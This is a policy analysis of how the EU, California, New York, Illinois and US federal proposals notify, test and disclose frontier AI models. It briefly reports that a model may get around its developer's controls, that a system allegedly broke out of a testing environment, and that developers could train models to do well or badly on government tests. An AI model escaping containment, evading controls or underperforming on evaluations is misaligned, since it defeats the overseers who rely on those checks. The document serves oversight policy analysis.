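They also discuss hybrids, in which a company comes under the law because of a model it develops, but its duties cover its wider conduct. They call these a sensible intermediate step. SB 53 is roughly such a hybrid. One frontier model makes a company a frontier developer, and a large developer's framework must cover its governance, cybersecurity and internal use of models. But SB 53 imposes the full duties only on companies with both high compute and high revenue, so the revenue test can only reduce the number of companies that have them.

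### Objections to judging by size

Bommasani and colleagues concluded in June 2025 that generic thresholds based on the developer were generally undesirable. Small companies can build influential and risky models, as China's DeepSeek had shown, and even Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had fairly small staffs. Such thresholds can also catch huge companies in other industries that are only experimenting with AI.

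SB 53 largely avoids covering companies that only experiment, because a retailer's revenue matters only if it has trained a frontier model. A rich private university that trained one would probably count as large, though, because the definition has no exception for academic research. The objection about small companies applies fully to SB 53. Yet Bommasani and colleagues also advise legislators to match the threshold to the purpose, and they accept revenue or staff numbers for a law meant to protect start-ups. On that reasoning, revenue is a fair way to decide which companies must pay for a detailed safety framework, but low revenue is a much weaker reason to excuse a company from telling the state about risks it has already assessed.

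Newsom thought SB 1047's focus on size would cover too much, as well as missing small, specialised models. In his veto message, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes, he objected that the bill would apply strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, whether or not the system was used in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data.

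A year after vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom signed SB 53, which also selects models by size and adds a revenue test. The best defence of this approach is that SB 53 requires far less than SB 1047, so it does little harm to companies it covers unnecessarily. But this does not address dangerous models from small companies, which the law still leaves out.

Ball and Ramakrishnan similarly concede that if models well behind the frontier could help many people make biological weapons, rules for the biggest companies would still be necessary but might not be enough. They say they "do not have any very good answer" for regulating the rest, and recommend heavy investment in making critical infrastructure more resilient.

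### Three developers

OpenAI is clearly a large frontier developer, so every duty in the table applies to it. OpenAI does not publish its compute totals, but Singer and Phillips-Robins reported in October 2025 that outside analysts estimated some of its recent models to be above 10^26 operations. Its revenue is far above $500 million.

A well-funded laboratory with few sales is a harder case. Start-ups of this kind rarely publish their revenue or training compute, so the figures below are invented. Suppose one has raised $3 billion, spends $1.5 billion a year on research and earns $20 million. It trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations, at a cost of about $420 million, and uses it only to speed up its own research. California treats the laboratory as a frontier developer but not a large one, so it does not need a safety framework. Because it has released nothing, it does not have to publish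 basic facts about the model. It also does not have to send the state summaries of the risks from internal use. The committee analysis justifies those summaries on the grounds that the most serious risks may emerge well before release, as they could at this laboratory.

Moonshot, a Chinese company, develops the Kimi models, which are among the leading models with downloadable weights. It described Kimi K2, from July 2025, as using 32 billion parameters on each token and training on 15.5 trillion tokens. The usual formula gives

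6 × (32 × 10^9) × (15.5 × 10^12) ≈ 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP

That is 3% of California's threshold, and would cost about $4 million at $2 per chip-hour. Later Kimi models, which this estimate doesn't cover, may have taken far more compute.

If one of Moonshot's models exceeded 10^26 operations, the company's location would not exempt it. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* interprets the three state laws as covering any developer whose models are accessible to users in the state. Moonshot's tier would then depend on its revenue, which outsiders cannot work out from a model's weights. If that revenue were below $500 million, Moonshot would have to give California basic facts about the model and report incidents, but it might never hear about many of them because other people run the copies. American companies that only host the model would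 not have to report those incidents either, because they are not frontier developers, as Davis Wright Tremaine notes of New York's law. Even if Moonshot counted as large, California might struggle to collect a fine from a company in China.

The table applies the main tests to all three.

| Test | OpenAI | Low-revenue laboratory | Moonshot, judged by Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53's large tier | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
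| SB 1047's compute and cost test | Probably covered | Covered | Not covered |
| $1 billion of AI research spending | Covered | Covered | Unclear |
| 45 million monthly users in the EU | Almost certainly covered | Not covered | Unclear |

California could cover low-revenue laboratories by treating a frontier developer as large if it had either high revenue or high research spending. SB 53 leaves room for such a proposal because it directs the Department of Technology to recommend a definition of "large frontier developer" that applies to "well-resourced frontier developers", and a company with billions from investors is well resourced even if it has little revenue. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) lists which companies the rules should cover among the choices California still faces as it implements the law.

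A spending test would not cover a capable model that was cheap to train. Outsiders would also find it hard to check, because a private company's research budget is no easier to see than its revenue, so the state would probably need the power to ask for accounts. Bommasani and colleagues point to an earlier AI rule in New York as a warning that a policy can fail when companies alone decide whether it applies to them.

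## Notifying a government about a model

A company covered by one of these laws may first have to tell a government that a model exists or soon will. The EU requires this for each model that crosses its compute threshold, usually before training starts. The American states ask large developers to identify themselves or summarise certain risks, but none requires notice of a training run.

### The EU procedure

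The European Commission expects providers to estimate a model's cumulative compute before pre-training begins. If the estimate meets the threshold of 10^25 operations, Article 52 of the AI Act requires the provider to notify the Commission promptly, and within two weeks at the latest.

The two weeks run from the day the provider knows the model will cross the threshold, which can be before training starts. A company that commits to a run in January and starts it in April has to notify in January or early February. The notification gives the compute estimate to two significant figures and describes the method, including any approximations. If the estimate is below the threshold, the provider does not have to notify but must keep monitoring its actual and expected compute. If it later learns that the model will cross the threshold, the two weeks begin then.

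The stricter duties usually begin later than the duty to notify. They apply once the model has high-impact capabilities, which the EU AI Act presumes when its total training compute passes 10^25 floating-point operations, so a provider may have several months between the two dates.

### Contesting the presumption

With its notification, a provider can argue that the model "exceptionally" does not present systemic risks. The most promising argument is that the model's capabilities will not match those of the most advanced models. The Commission accepts this type of argument because the Act defines systemic risks as specific to high-impact capabilities, so a model without those capabilities cannot present such risks in the legal sense.

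The provider should support its case with benchmark results or, if the model does not exist yet, with forecasts of them. A scaling analysis can produce these forecasts by extrapolating from smaller training runs. The Commission also strongly advises providers to include anything else that affects capability, such as the model's architecture, the number of parameters and training examples, how the provider filtered its data, and the tools the model will use.

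The burden of proof is on the provider. Its arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question, so evidence that leaves the matter open is not enough. The Commission also considers how far the total number of operations exceeds the threshold. A provider therefore has a better chance of rebutting the presumption for a model at 1.4 × 10^25 operations than for one at 2 × 10^26.

A provider can instead accept that its model is among the most advanced but argue that the model presents no systemic risk. This is much harder, because the Commission does not accept planned or existing safeguards as a reason. A model trained to refuse questions about dangerous viruses may still have the knowledge, and someone may get past the refusals. The provider can count its safeguards towards its separate duty to reduce risks. The guidelines give no example of an argument of this kind that would succeed.

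Before the Commission rejects a provider's arguments, it must send the provider a draft decision and let the provider see the Commission's file and respond. The guidelines set no deadline for the decision, and contesting the presumption does not suspend the provider's duties. Companies therefore cannot use a weak case to delay compliance, but a provider with a good case must also pay for compliance while it waits.

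If the Commission rejects the arguments, the duties apply from the moment the model met the condition. If it accepts them, the duties end on the day it informs the provider. After an acceptance, the provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially, or if it learns that the information behind the decision was substantially wrong or incomplete. The Commission can also still designate the model under Annex XIII.

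The Act lets providers argue against the presumption in their notification, but this is often due before training, when they have only forecasts. The guidelines describe no later procedure for a provider that accepted the presumption and then found that its finished model was mediocre, or for one whose model rivals have overtaken. A cautious provider would probably include its arguments when it notifies, even if they were speculative.

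### A timeline for an invented model

Halvard, an invented Swedish company, plans a language model that will take 1.2 × 10^25 operations to pre-train and another 2 × 10^24 for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Its 2,900 H100 chips, running at 40% of peak speed, perform about 10^23 operations a day.

| Date | Event | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| 11 January 2027 | Halvard approves the run and reserves the chips | It knows the model will cross 10^25, so the two weeks begin |
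| 25 January | It reports 1.4 × 10^25 operations and forecasts scores well below the best models | This is the last day to notify |
| 1 February | Pre-training starts | The model's lifecycle begins |
| 12 May | The total passes 10^25 | The presumption and the stricter duties apply |
| 30 June | The Commission accepts Halvard's arguments | The stricter duties end |
| 1 September | Halvard releases the model | The ordinary duties for general-purpose models apply |
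| 1 December | More reinforcement learning brings the model level with its best rivals | Halvard must notify again, and the Commission may reverse its decision |

Had the Commission rejected the arguments on 30 June, the stricter duties would have continued without a break from 12 May.

Staying silent until the release would benefit Halvard only if the Commission never found out. If it did find out, the Commission could designate the model because of the missing notification and fine the company, and the duties would still date from 12 May. By 1 September, Halvard could have been in breach of them for 16 weeks.

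### The federal scheme of 2023 and 2024

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 asked for more information than the EU does. Companies that were developing potential dual-use foundation models, or intended to, had to tell the federal government on an ongoing basis about:

- their current and planned training, including how they protected it from physical attacks and hackers
- who owned and held the model weights, and how they were protected
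- the results of certain safety tests

Anyone who acquired or held a large computing cluster also had to report where it was and how much computing power it had.

In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a regulation to make this reporting routine. Each quarter, companies would have told the bureau about any training run above 10^26 operations that was under way or planned to start within six months. They would also have reported computing clusters above a set speed. The bureau would then have sent them questions on the topics in the order, and they would have had 30 days to answer.

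The US Commerce Department's proposal had no equivalent of the EU's rebuttal and little need for one, because reporting a model led mainly to more questions about it. In the EU, a notification normally leads to duties to assess and reduce risks, which a provider may have good reason to contest.

The legal authority was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president collect information about industries that national defence depends on. Commerce argued that the government needed to know whether American companies could supply safe and reliable AI for defence. The law is a reasonable basis for surveying an industry, but critics thought that permanent reporting by private AI developers stretched it too far.

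The scheme also depended on the president's support. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before Commerce had finalized its proposal. A statute would have been harder to undo, and senators had proposed one. The U.S. Congress' *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024) counted a company as a developer as soon as it took steps to start a training run, but the bill did not become law.

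### What the states require instead

New York comes closest to a notification duty. From 2027, large frontier developers must file a disclosure statement with the Department of Financial Services before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, according to the Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*. Illinois has a similar duty, according to a guide to the law from Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to governments. California has no such duty. The table compares the two state filings with the one in the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill.

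| | New York | Illinois | FRONTIER Act (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency | A new under secretary of commerce for AI security |
| Main contents | Names, addresses and, for private companies, owners of 5% or more | Identity, addresses, ownership and contacts | Names, addresses, owners and three contacts |
| Renewal | Every two years, or when ownership changes | Every year, or after a material change | Every year, or earlier after certain changes |
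| Penalty for not filing | $1,000 a day | $1,000 a day | $10,000 a day |

All three filings describe the company rather than the model. Tarnbrook, the hypothetical San Francisco company that plans to train a model using 2 × 10^26 operations, would tell New York who owns it and where its offices are. It would not have to report the size of the training run or its start date, although *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* notes that the state's new office can add reporting requirements.

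The New York duty is also slightly circular for a company's first frontier model. The statement is due before development, but the filing duty applies only to frontier developers. Under the definitions in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), a company becomes a frontier developer when it starts to train such a model and has used, or intends to use, enough compute. A careful company would file shortly before it starts training.

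The states learn about particular models mainly from the basic facts that developers publish at deployment and from large developers' summaries of the risks from using their models internally. New York requires these summaries every three months unless the developer and the office agree on another reasonable schedule. Illinois has the same rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. In California, the developer can choose another reasonable schedule and inform the state in writing.

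New York's text requires a summary of "any assessment" of these risks, so a developer that made no assessment in a given quarter would seem to have nothing to send. The developer's safety framework limits its freedom to skip assessments, because the framework must explain how the developer assesses and manages risks from internal use, and the developer has to follow it. But the developer writes the framework and can decide how often to make assessments.

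### The federal bills of 2026

The most detailed federal proposal is H.R. 9925, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. The bill keeps the states' threshold of 10^26 operations but replaces their revenue test. A frontier developer would count as large if, over the preceding 36 months, it had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. Large developers would have to register and pay a fee before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model.

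Like the state filings, registration would not tell the government about individual training runs, and it would not always come before training. A company would have until a year after enactment or 90 days after it first qualified as large, whichever was later, to register. After that first year, a newcomer could finish the first 90 days of a 120-day training run before the deadline.

The definition of "frontier developer" could delay registration further. It covers a company that has "initiated the training" of a frontier model, but leaves out New York's reference to the compute a company intends to use. A frontier model is one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. A company halfway through its first run could therefore argue that it had not yet started training a frontier model as defined. This reading would make "initiated" almost pointless, so a court might well reject it,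 but Congress could prevent the dispute by adding New York's wording.

The bill is stronger on models already in use. Large developers would send the new under secretary a summary of "an assessment" of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. This wording seems to require them to make an assessment each time, unlike New York's "any assessment". The government could also suspend the development, deployment or internal use of a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

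Without notice of training runs, however, officials might learn of such a risk late. They would have the quarterly summaries and incident reports. For developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending over three years, they would also have reports from a licensed outside assessor at least every six months, but a 120-day run could begin and end between two of these reports. The assessor would have to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the government within 72 hours, but that period would start only when the assessor found the risk.

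H.R. 9925 would also block state rules on transparency, auditing and incident reporting for catastrophic risks from frontier AI. Trahan's office lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets in its summary, so the state filings would probably end.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), introduced by Representative Nathaniel Moran on 25 June, would instead have the Commerce Department decide which models are covered, based on capability or other thresholds, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). The bill covers discoveries as well as incidents. A developer would have seven days to report that a covered model could materially help people make weapons of mass destruction or carry out serious cyberattacks, or had shown without prompting that it could greatly speed up AI research.

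Requiring developers to notify the government within seven days of finding a dangerous capability would give it the information it most wants, whether or not the model is released. But the seven days begin only when the developer "knows, or reasonably believes" that its model has such a capability, so a company that tested its models carefully would have more to report than one that did not. The government would also hear about the model only after it had become dangerous, too late to check how well the company had protected the training run.

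Two other bills in the U.S. Congress would require information about models. H.R. 8094 would direct regulators to make companies submit specified information about each foundation model they provide. S. 2938, introduced in the Senate, would require details of a model's training and architecture. Developers that did not comply could not deploy the model and would face fines of at least $1 million a day. The bill covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and assigns testing to the Energy Department, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

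Senators were also negotiating separate measures in September. *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026) describes one that would let the commerce secretary ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026) describes another that would have the Federal Trade Commission enforce disclosure duties.

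None of these bills was close to becoming law. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### What early notice costs

Early notice gives an authority time to ask questions, plan its own evaluation and find out, before the weights exist, how the company will protect them. In the timeline above, the Commission hears from Halvard more than seven months before the release.

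Even a sound compute estimate can turn out wrong because plans change. A company may cancel a run, shorten it or lose weeks to faulty hardware. If Halvard cancelled its run in March, the only harm from its notification would have been some unnecessary paperwork for both sides. The Commerce proposal would probably have produced more false alarms, because it covered plans up to six months ahead.

Forecasts of capability are much less reliable, and only the EU procedure depends on them. A provider that wants to avoid the stricter duties has a reason to predict modest results. The duty to send a second notification limits the damage from an honest mistake, but it relies on the same provider to report that its prediction was too low.

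Leaks are a more serious worry for companies. A rival that learns the date and size of a training run can estimate when a new model will arrive and how good it may be. The EU's basic notification contains little more than the compute estimate and the method used to calculate it. But a provider that contests the presumption is advised to add details of the model's architecture, data methods and training techniques, which may be its most valuable secrets. Some providers might accept the stricter duties rather than send those details to a government office.

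The Commerce scheme also carried a security risk. A database of who holds the most valuable weights, where the computing clusters are and how companies protect them would be very useful to a foreign intelligence service. The bureau could have reduced this risk by collecting less detail about security measures, but those details were one reason for the scheme.

Laws can restrict who sees the reports. New York exempts internal-use assessments from its freedom of information law and limits access to authorised staff. H.R. 9925 would also restrict access within the federal government, but it would let state attorneys general opt in to receive the reports, so dozens of offices might hold copies. Under Moran's bill, Commerce would inform ten congressional leaders and committee chairs of each report.

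Moran's bill also limits how governments can use the information. They could use a report to respond to a danger, but not to regulate the developer or take enforcement action against it, except for breaking the reporting rules. This should make companies more candid. But an agency that learned of reckless conduct from a report would have to establish it from other evidence before it could penalise the company.

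An authority also needs enough staff to read what it receives. The LessWrong post *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* lists safety frameworks, transparency reports, disclosure statements, audits and outside assessments among the documents the new under secretary would receive. A one-page notice of a planned training run would add little to this reading and might help officials decide what to read first.

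### Models that never reach the market

The EU's procedure is weakest for models that a company does not release. The AI Act applies to providers that place a model on the Union market, and its definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. Under Recital 112, providers should know before training ends whether they will cross the threshold, which suggests that notice can be due before then. The exclusion, read literally, could rule out such early notice, but the two provisions are consistent if the duty to notify early applies to models that the company intends to place on the market.

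According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model used internally counts as placed on the market if the internal process is essential for providing a product or service to others, or if it affects the rights of people in the Union. A bank that trained a large model and used it only to decide on loans would therefore be covered.

It is much less clear whether the rules cover an AI company that uses a model only to speed up its own research. Suppose the model writes most of the code for the company's next chatbot, which it sells in Europe. The company could call this research and development. The Commission could reply that the chatbot would not exist without the model, so the model is essential to a product. Both arguments are reasonable, and the company would be tempted to rely on the first and not notify the Commission.

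In the United States, members of Congress and campaigners have become more concerned about internal models since July 2026. When the FRONTIER Act's sponsors announced it, Representative Erin Houchin said that an advanced AI system had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week, according to Rep. Jay Obernolte's office. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported that another sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted in August to add language on containing models. In a letter to the Senate published by the advocacy group ARI (2026), a coalition asked for more examination of models before companies deploy them, whether internally or externally.

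The low-revenue laboratory from the previous section, which earns $20 million a year, does not have to send the states summaries of internal risks. The FRONTIER Act would eventually cover it, because after three years its revenue would total $60 million, above the bill's $50 million minimum, and its spending would far exceed $1 billion. But a laboratory with no sales would never count as large, however much it spent. The sponsors could close this gap by removing the revenue condition from the tier for large developers.

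Executive Order 14110 would have covered both laboratories, because its reporting duty depended on training, not on sales or revenue. Of the schemes described here, it came closest to giving a government early notice of a powerful model that its developer never meant to sell. No law now in force in the EU or the United States clearly provides such notice.

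## Sharing safety test results

A government that knows a model exists will usually want to know what the model can do. It may receive four kinds of material:

- documents that describe the model, such as its design, training data and intended uses
- results of the developer's own safety tests
- results of tests by outside evaluators
- access to the model, so that officials can test it themselves

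Officials can learn what a model can do from the developer's documents, the developer's test results, outside evaluators, or their own tests, and each source requires a different amount of trust in the developer. Suppose a new model can find serious flaws in banking software. The documents might show only that the developer trained it on a lot of code. The developer's test results would reveal the ability only if the developer tested for it and reported what it found. Outside evaluators have less reason to play down a bad result, but the developer usually decides how much access they get. Officials with access to the model can run whatever tests they like, including classified ones, but they need expert staff and enough time.

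The table shows how each set of rules applies to developers in its strictest tier. The EU entries on test results apply to companies that have signed the Code of Practice.

| Rules | Documents | Developer's results | Outside results | Government's own tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Confidential, on request | Full report to the AI Office by release; sometimes a public summary | Included in the report, with exceptions | The Commission can demand access |
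| California and New York | Basic facts and a safety framework, public | Public summaries at release; confidential summaries on internal use | Only how far outsiders were involved | None |
| Illinois | Much as in California | Much as in California | Outside audit from 2028 | None |
| US federal | None required | None required | None required | Voluntary, before release |

### Documents and reports in the EU

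Article 53 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation of each model's tasks, architecture, size, training method, data, computing resources and energy use. For a model with systemic risk, the provider must also document its evaluation methods and results and describe any adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The provider must share this documentation only if the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, or a national authority asks for it. The Act requires providers to publish only a summary of the training data, although Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models* lists technical documentation among the things developers must publish.

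The Code of Practice adds two documents for models with systemic risk. The Safety and Security Framework describes how the company handles risk in general. It sets out when the company will test its models, how much risk it will accept, what safeguards it will add at each risk level, and when it expects its models to reach the next level. It must also name who is responsible. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four roles a company must assign: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring how it is managed, and providing assurance that the process works.

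The Model Report applies the framework to one model. In it, the provider:

- describes the model and how it expects people to use it
- explains why it considers the risks acceptable, and what would make them unacceptable
- reports how it identified, tested and reduced each systemic risk
- includes reports from outside evaluators, as far as confidentiality agreements allow, or explains why there are none

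For each relevant evaluation, the report must contain at least five randomly chosen samples of what the testers asked and how the model responded. The samples help officials interpret the scores. A score of 20% on a virology test is reassuring if the model tried every question and got most of them wrong, but much less so if it refused to answer most of them, because someone may find a way around the refusals.

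Suppose Tarnbrook, the invented San Francisco company, signs the Code, notifies the Commission on 1 February 2027 and releases its model in Europe on 1 February 2028. It must complete its framework within four weeks of notifying, by 1 March 2027, and then give the AI Office a copy within five business days. The Model Report is due by the day of release. If the AI Office considers Tarnbrook to be acting in good faith, the company can send an interim report by then and the full one within another 15 business days, by 22 February 2028.

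The AI Office would therefore learn almost 11 months before the release how Tarnbrook planned to judge its model, but it might not see any test results until the model was on sale. The Code does not require anyone to approve the report before release. This makes reporting a much lighter requirement than a licence, but if officials find a serious problem in the report, people will already be using the model.

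A provider must update the report when it has reason to think its case for accepting the risks no longer holds. It must update the reports for its most capable models at least every six months, unless nothing relevant has changed or it will release a more capable model within a month.

Signatories must also have outside evaluators test the model. CSIS explains that a provider can skip this step if its model is similar to one already considered safe enough, or if it can't find suitable experts. Industry objected that even this went beyond the Act. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the Code's working group on technical risk mitigation, insisted that companies should not "grade their own homework". The exception for similar models still lets them do some of this grading, because the provider makes the comparison.

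The public may see little of this, because signatories publish summaries of the framework and Model Report only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. Companies that have not signed the Code don't have to write a Model Report, but the Commission has warned that it may send them more requests for information.

### Open-source models

A provider of an open-source model does not have to keep technical documentation or write separate documentation for companies that build on the model. It still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of its training data. To qualify for these exemptions, it must release the model under a licence that lets anyone use, modify and share it, and must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. The Commission's guidelines exclude licences that allow only research or non-commercial use or that restrict companies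 with very many users. A provider that charges for the model does not qualify either.

The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk, so the provider of an open model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations normally has the same duties as the provider of a closed one.

The timing of the Model Report works poorly for open models. If officials find a flaw in a closed model a week after its release, the provider can change or withdraw the model. With an open model, thousands of people may have downloaded the weights by then, and updating the report six months later won't change their copies. An earlier deadline for open models with systemic risk would partly solve this problem.

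### The Commission's powers and first requests

Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission can request a provider's documentation and any other information it needs to check compliance. Under Article 92, it can also evaluate the model, but only if the information it has collected is insufficient to judge compliance or it wants to investigate systemic risks, for example after an alert from its scientific panel. For an evaluation, it can demand access to the model, including its source code, through an online connection or other technical means. It can fine a provider that refuses access or supplies misleading information.

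The AI Office used these powers within weeks of getting them. It sent its first formal requests to providers of general-purpose models on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties to evaluate models, reduce risks, report incidents and maintain security. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, infers that the AI Office expects providers to have already worked out whether their models have systemic risk, drafted their documentation, appointed a representative, and either signed the Code or found another way to comply.

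The AI Office titled each letter a "simple request for information". In EU competition law, a company may decline to answer a simple request, though any answer it gives must not be misleading. But the AI Act allows fines for failing to comply with a request, so a provider would be unwise to assume from the title that it may decline.

The AI Office has also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on other companies' models. These may matter as much as the formal requests, because officials can learn from them where to look. The office's 36 evaluation staff barely outnumber the 33 models that Epoch AI had counted above the compute threshold by June 2025. The Commission can appoint independent experts to run evaluations, and the AI Office has a new lead scientific adviser to support this work, but the office will probably read reports on most models and test only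 a few.

### What the states make developers publish

The state laws rely much more on publication. In California, a large frontier developer must publish a safety framework that explains how it decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, what safeguards it applies, how it protects unreleased weights, whether it uses outside assessors, and how it manages risks from its own use of the model, including the risk that the model gets around the company's controls. The developer must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

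Companies wrote such documents before any law required them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* traces the idea to METR's own work in 2023 and lists twelve developers that had published one. SB 53 mainly made a voluntary promise binding. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends this approach as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

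One benefit is that a company that quietly drops a test it promised in its framework is now breaking the law. But each developer still decides what to promise. Two companies can both comply fully even if one's framework commits it to month-long laboratory trials with novices and the other's commits it to a multiple-choice quiz.

A developer that releases a new or substantially modified frontier model must publish a transparency report. Every frontier developer must include certain basic facts, and large frontier developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The report can be part of the "system card" that many companies already publish with a new model. Unlike the EU's Model Report, the transparency report doesn't have to include samples from the tests.

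Large developers send California summaries of the risks from using their models internally, by default every three months. The state's public records law does not apply to these summaries, so a developer can be franker in them than in a document its rivals will read. They are also the only ones of these documents that may cover a model before anyone outside the company can use it. But the state receives a summary of an assessment rather than the test results, and SB 53 does not give officials access to the model to check it.

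Singer, Bateman and colleagues describe SB 53's approach as "trust but verify", in which companies design their own risk management and government bodies check what they disclose. They also conclude that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluation. So far, the law has provided much more for companies' own risk management than for government checks on their disclosures.

According to CSIS, California legislators added a requirement for outside evaluation to their bill in July 2025 but removed it before the final vote, and the first version of New York's bill had a similar requirement that fierce opposition helped to remove. Both states now ask developers only to disclose whether they used outside evaluators. Illinois kept its requirement, which takes effect in January 2028. How much it adds will depend on what the auditors check. An auditor could confirm that a company ran every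 test in its framework without running any new ones, which would reveal whether the company had kept its promises but not whether its tests were weak.

### Testing by agreement with CAISI

No US federal law requires developers to share test results. The government gets access to models through developers' agreements with CAISI. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first agreements when CAISI was still called the US AI Safety Institute. CSIS reports that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI have since signed agreements too.

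The first two agreements let the government receive major new models before and after their public release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the agreements did not provide for telling the public about the tests and did not include every frontier company. Meta, for example, is not among the five companies that CSIS names.

CAISI gets a chance to test a model before its release, which none of the three states gets. But a developer that dislikes the tests can presumably end the agreement, while a provider in the EU can be fined for refusing.

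### The voluntary framework of June 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. The White House then considered reviewing the most capable models before release. According to CSIS, Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, spoke of a process in which models would be "released in the wild after they've been proven safe".

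The executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June was milder. Besides giving the government early access to a "covered frontier model", developers can ask whether a model under development counts as one, and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, that will also get early access. The order requires the framework to protect confidentiality, cybersecurity and intellectual property.

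EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* reports that a draft provided for a review of up to 90 days before public release, and that industry representatives argued this would slow products down. The signed order allows up to 30 days, counted back from the release to other trusted partners. Officials could still have more than 30 days before general release, because the public might get the model later than the partners do. For example, a developer could give access to the government on 1 September, to its partners on 1 October and to the public in November. Because 30 days is a maximum, a developer could also offer the government only a week.

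The White House announced in early August that it had finished the framework, but it would not disclose the contents or who had seen them, as Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported. What outsiders know comes mostly from people who spoke to journalists:

- It focuses on the best models from American developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and exempts open-weight models, three unnamed people told Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*.
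- More than ten companies reviewed it at the White House on 4 August, and some attendees were still discussing whether they needed another meeting to settle details, according to Gao (2026), in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*.

The order does not include the exemption for open-weight models. The exemption has little effect while those models lag behind the best closed ones, since they might not reach the order's classified threshold for cyber ability. But if one did, the government would have less chance to examine it than a closed model, even though nobody can withdraw an open-weight model once it is released.

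The advocacy group Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on 1 September (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). It also wanted to know who the trusted partners were and what legal authority the government relied on. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the two sides reached an agreement later that month, but that the administration still declined to produce key documents. According to *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), from the small website Bot Mutiny, officials listed 30 records totalling 60 pages on 30 October and withheld every page. One is a seven-page "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", for which they cited exemptions for classified information, information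 that other laws keep secret, and internal deliberations.

The government has good reasons to classify the hacking tests, since a developer could train its model to do well or badly on them and an attacker could learn what the government worries about. Those are much weaker reasons to keep the whole framework secret, because the government could publish how long a review lasts, who decides and how a company can object without revealing any test questions.

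### The directive of 12 June

Ten days after the order, the government used a different power. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, with safeguards that passed certain dangerous requests to an older model. On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick directed the company to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. Anthropic withdrew both models entirely, perhaps because it had no quick way to check every user's nationality. They returned on 1 July, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026).

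The directive cited national security. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* said the apparent trigger was Amazon's report of a jailbreak, a way to get past a model's safeguards. The article criticised the government for acting without a formal test or an agreed threshold.

The legal basis was export control. American rules can treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national as an export, even inside the United States. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog calls this a strained fit for a chatbot. The outputs a foreign user might obtain do not exist until the user asks for them, and Commerce has previously said that potential access does not count as a release. Officials could in principle have put the models themselves on the control list, but the category for model weights came from a Biden-era rule that the Trump administration rescinded in May 2025.

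### Whether this amounts to licensing

Two weeks after the directive, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of trusted partners. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) quotes the company as saying that it did not think such a process "should become the long-term default". On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

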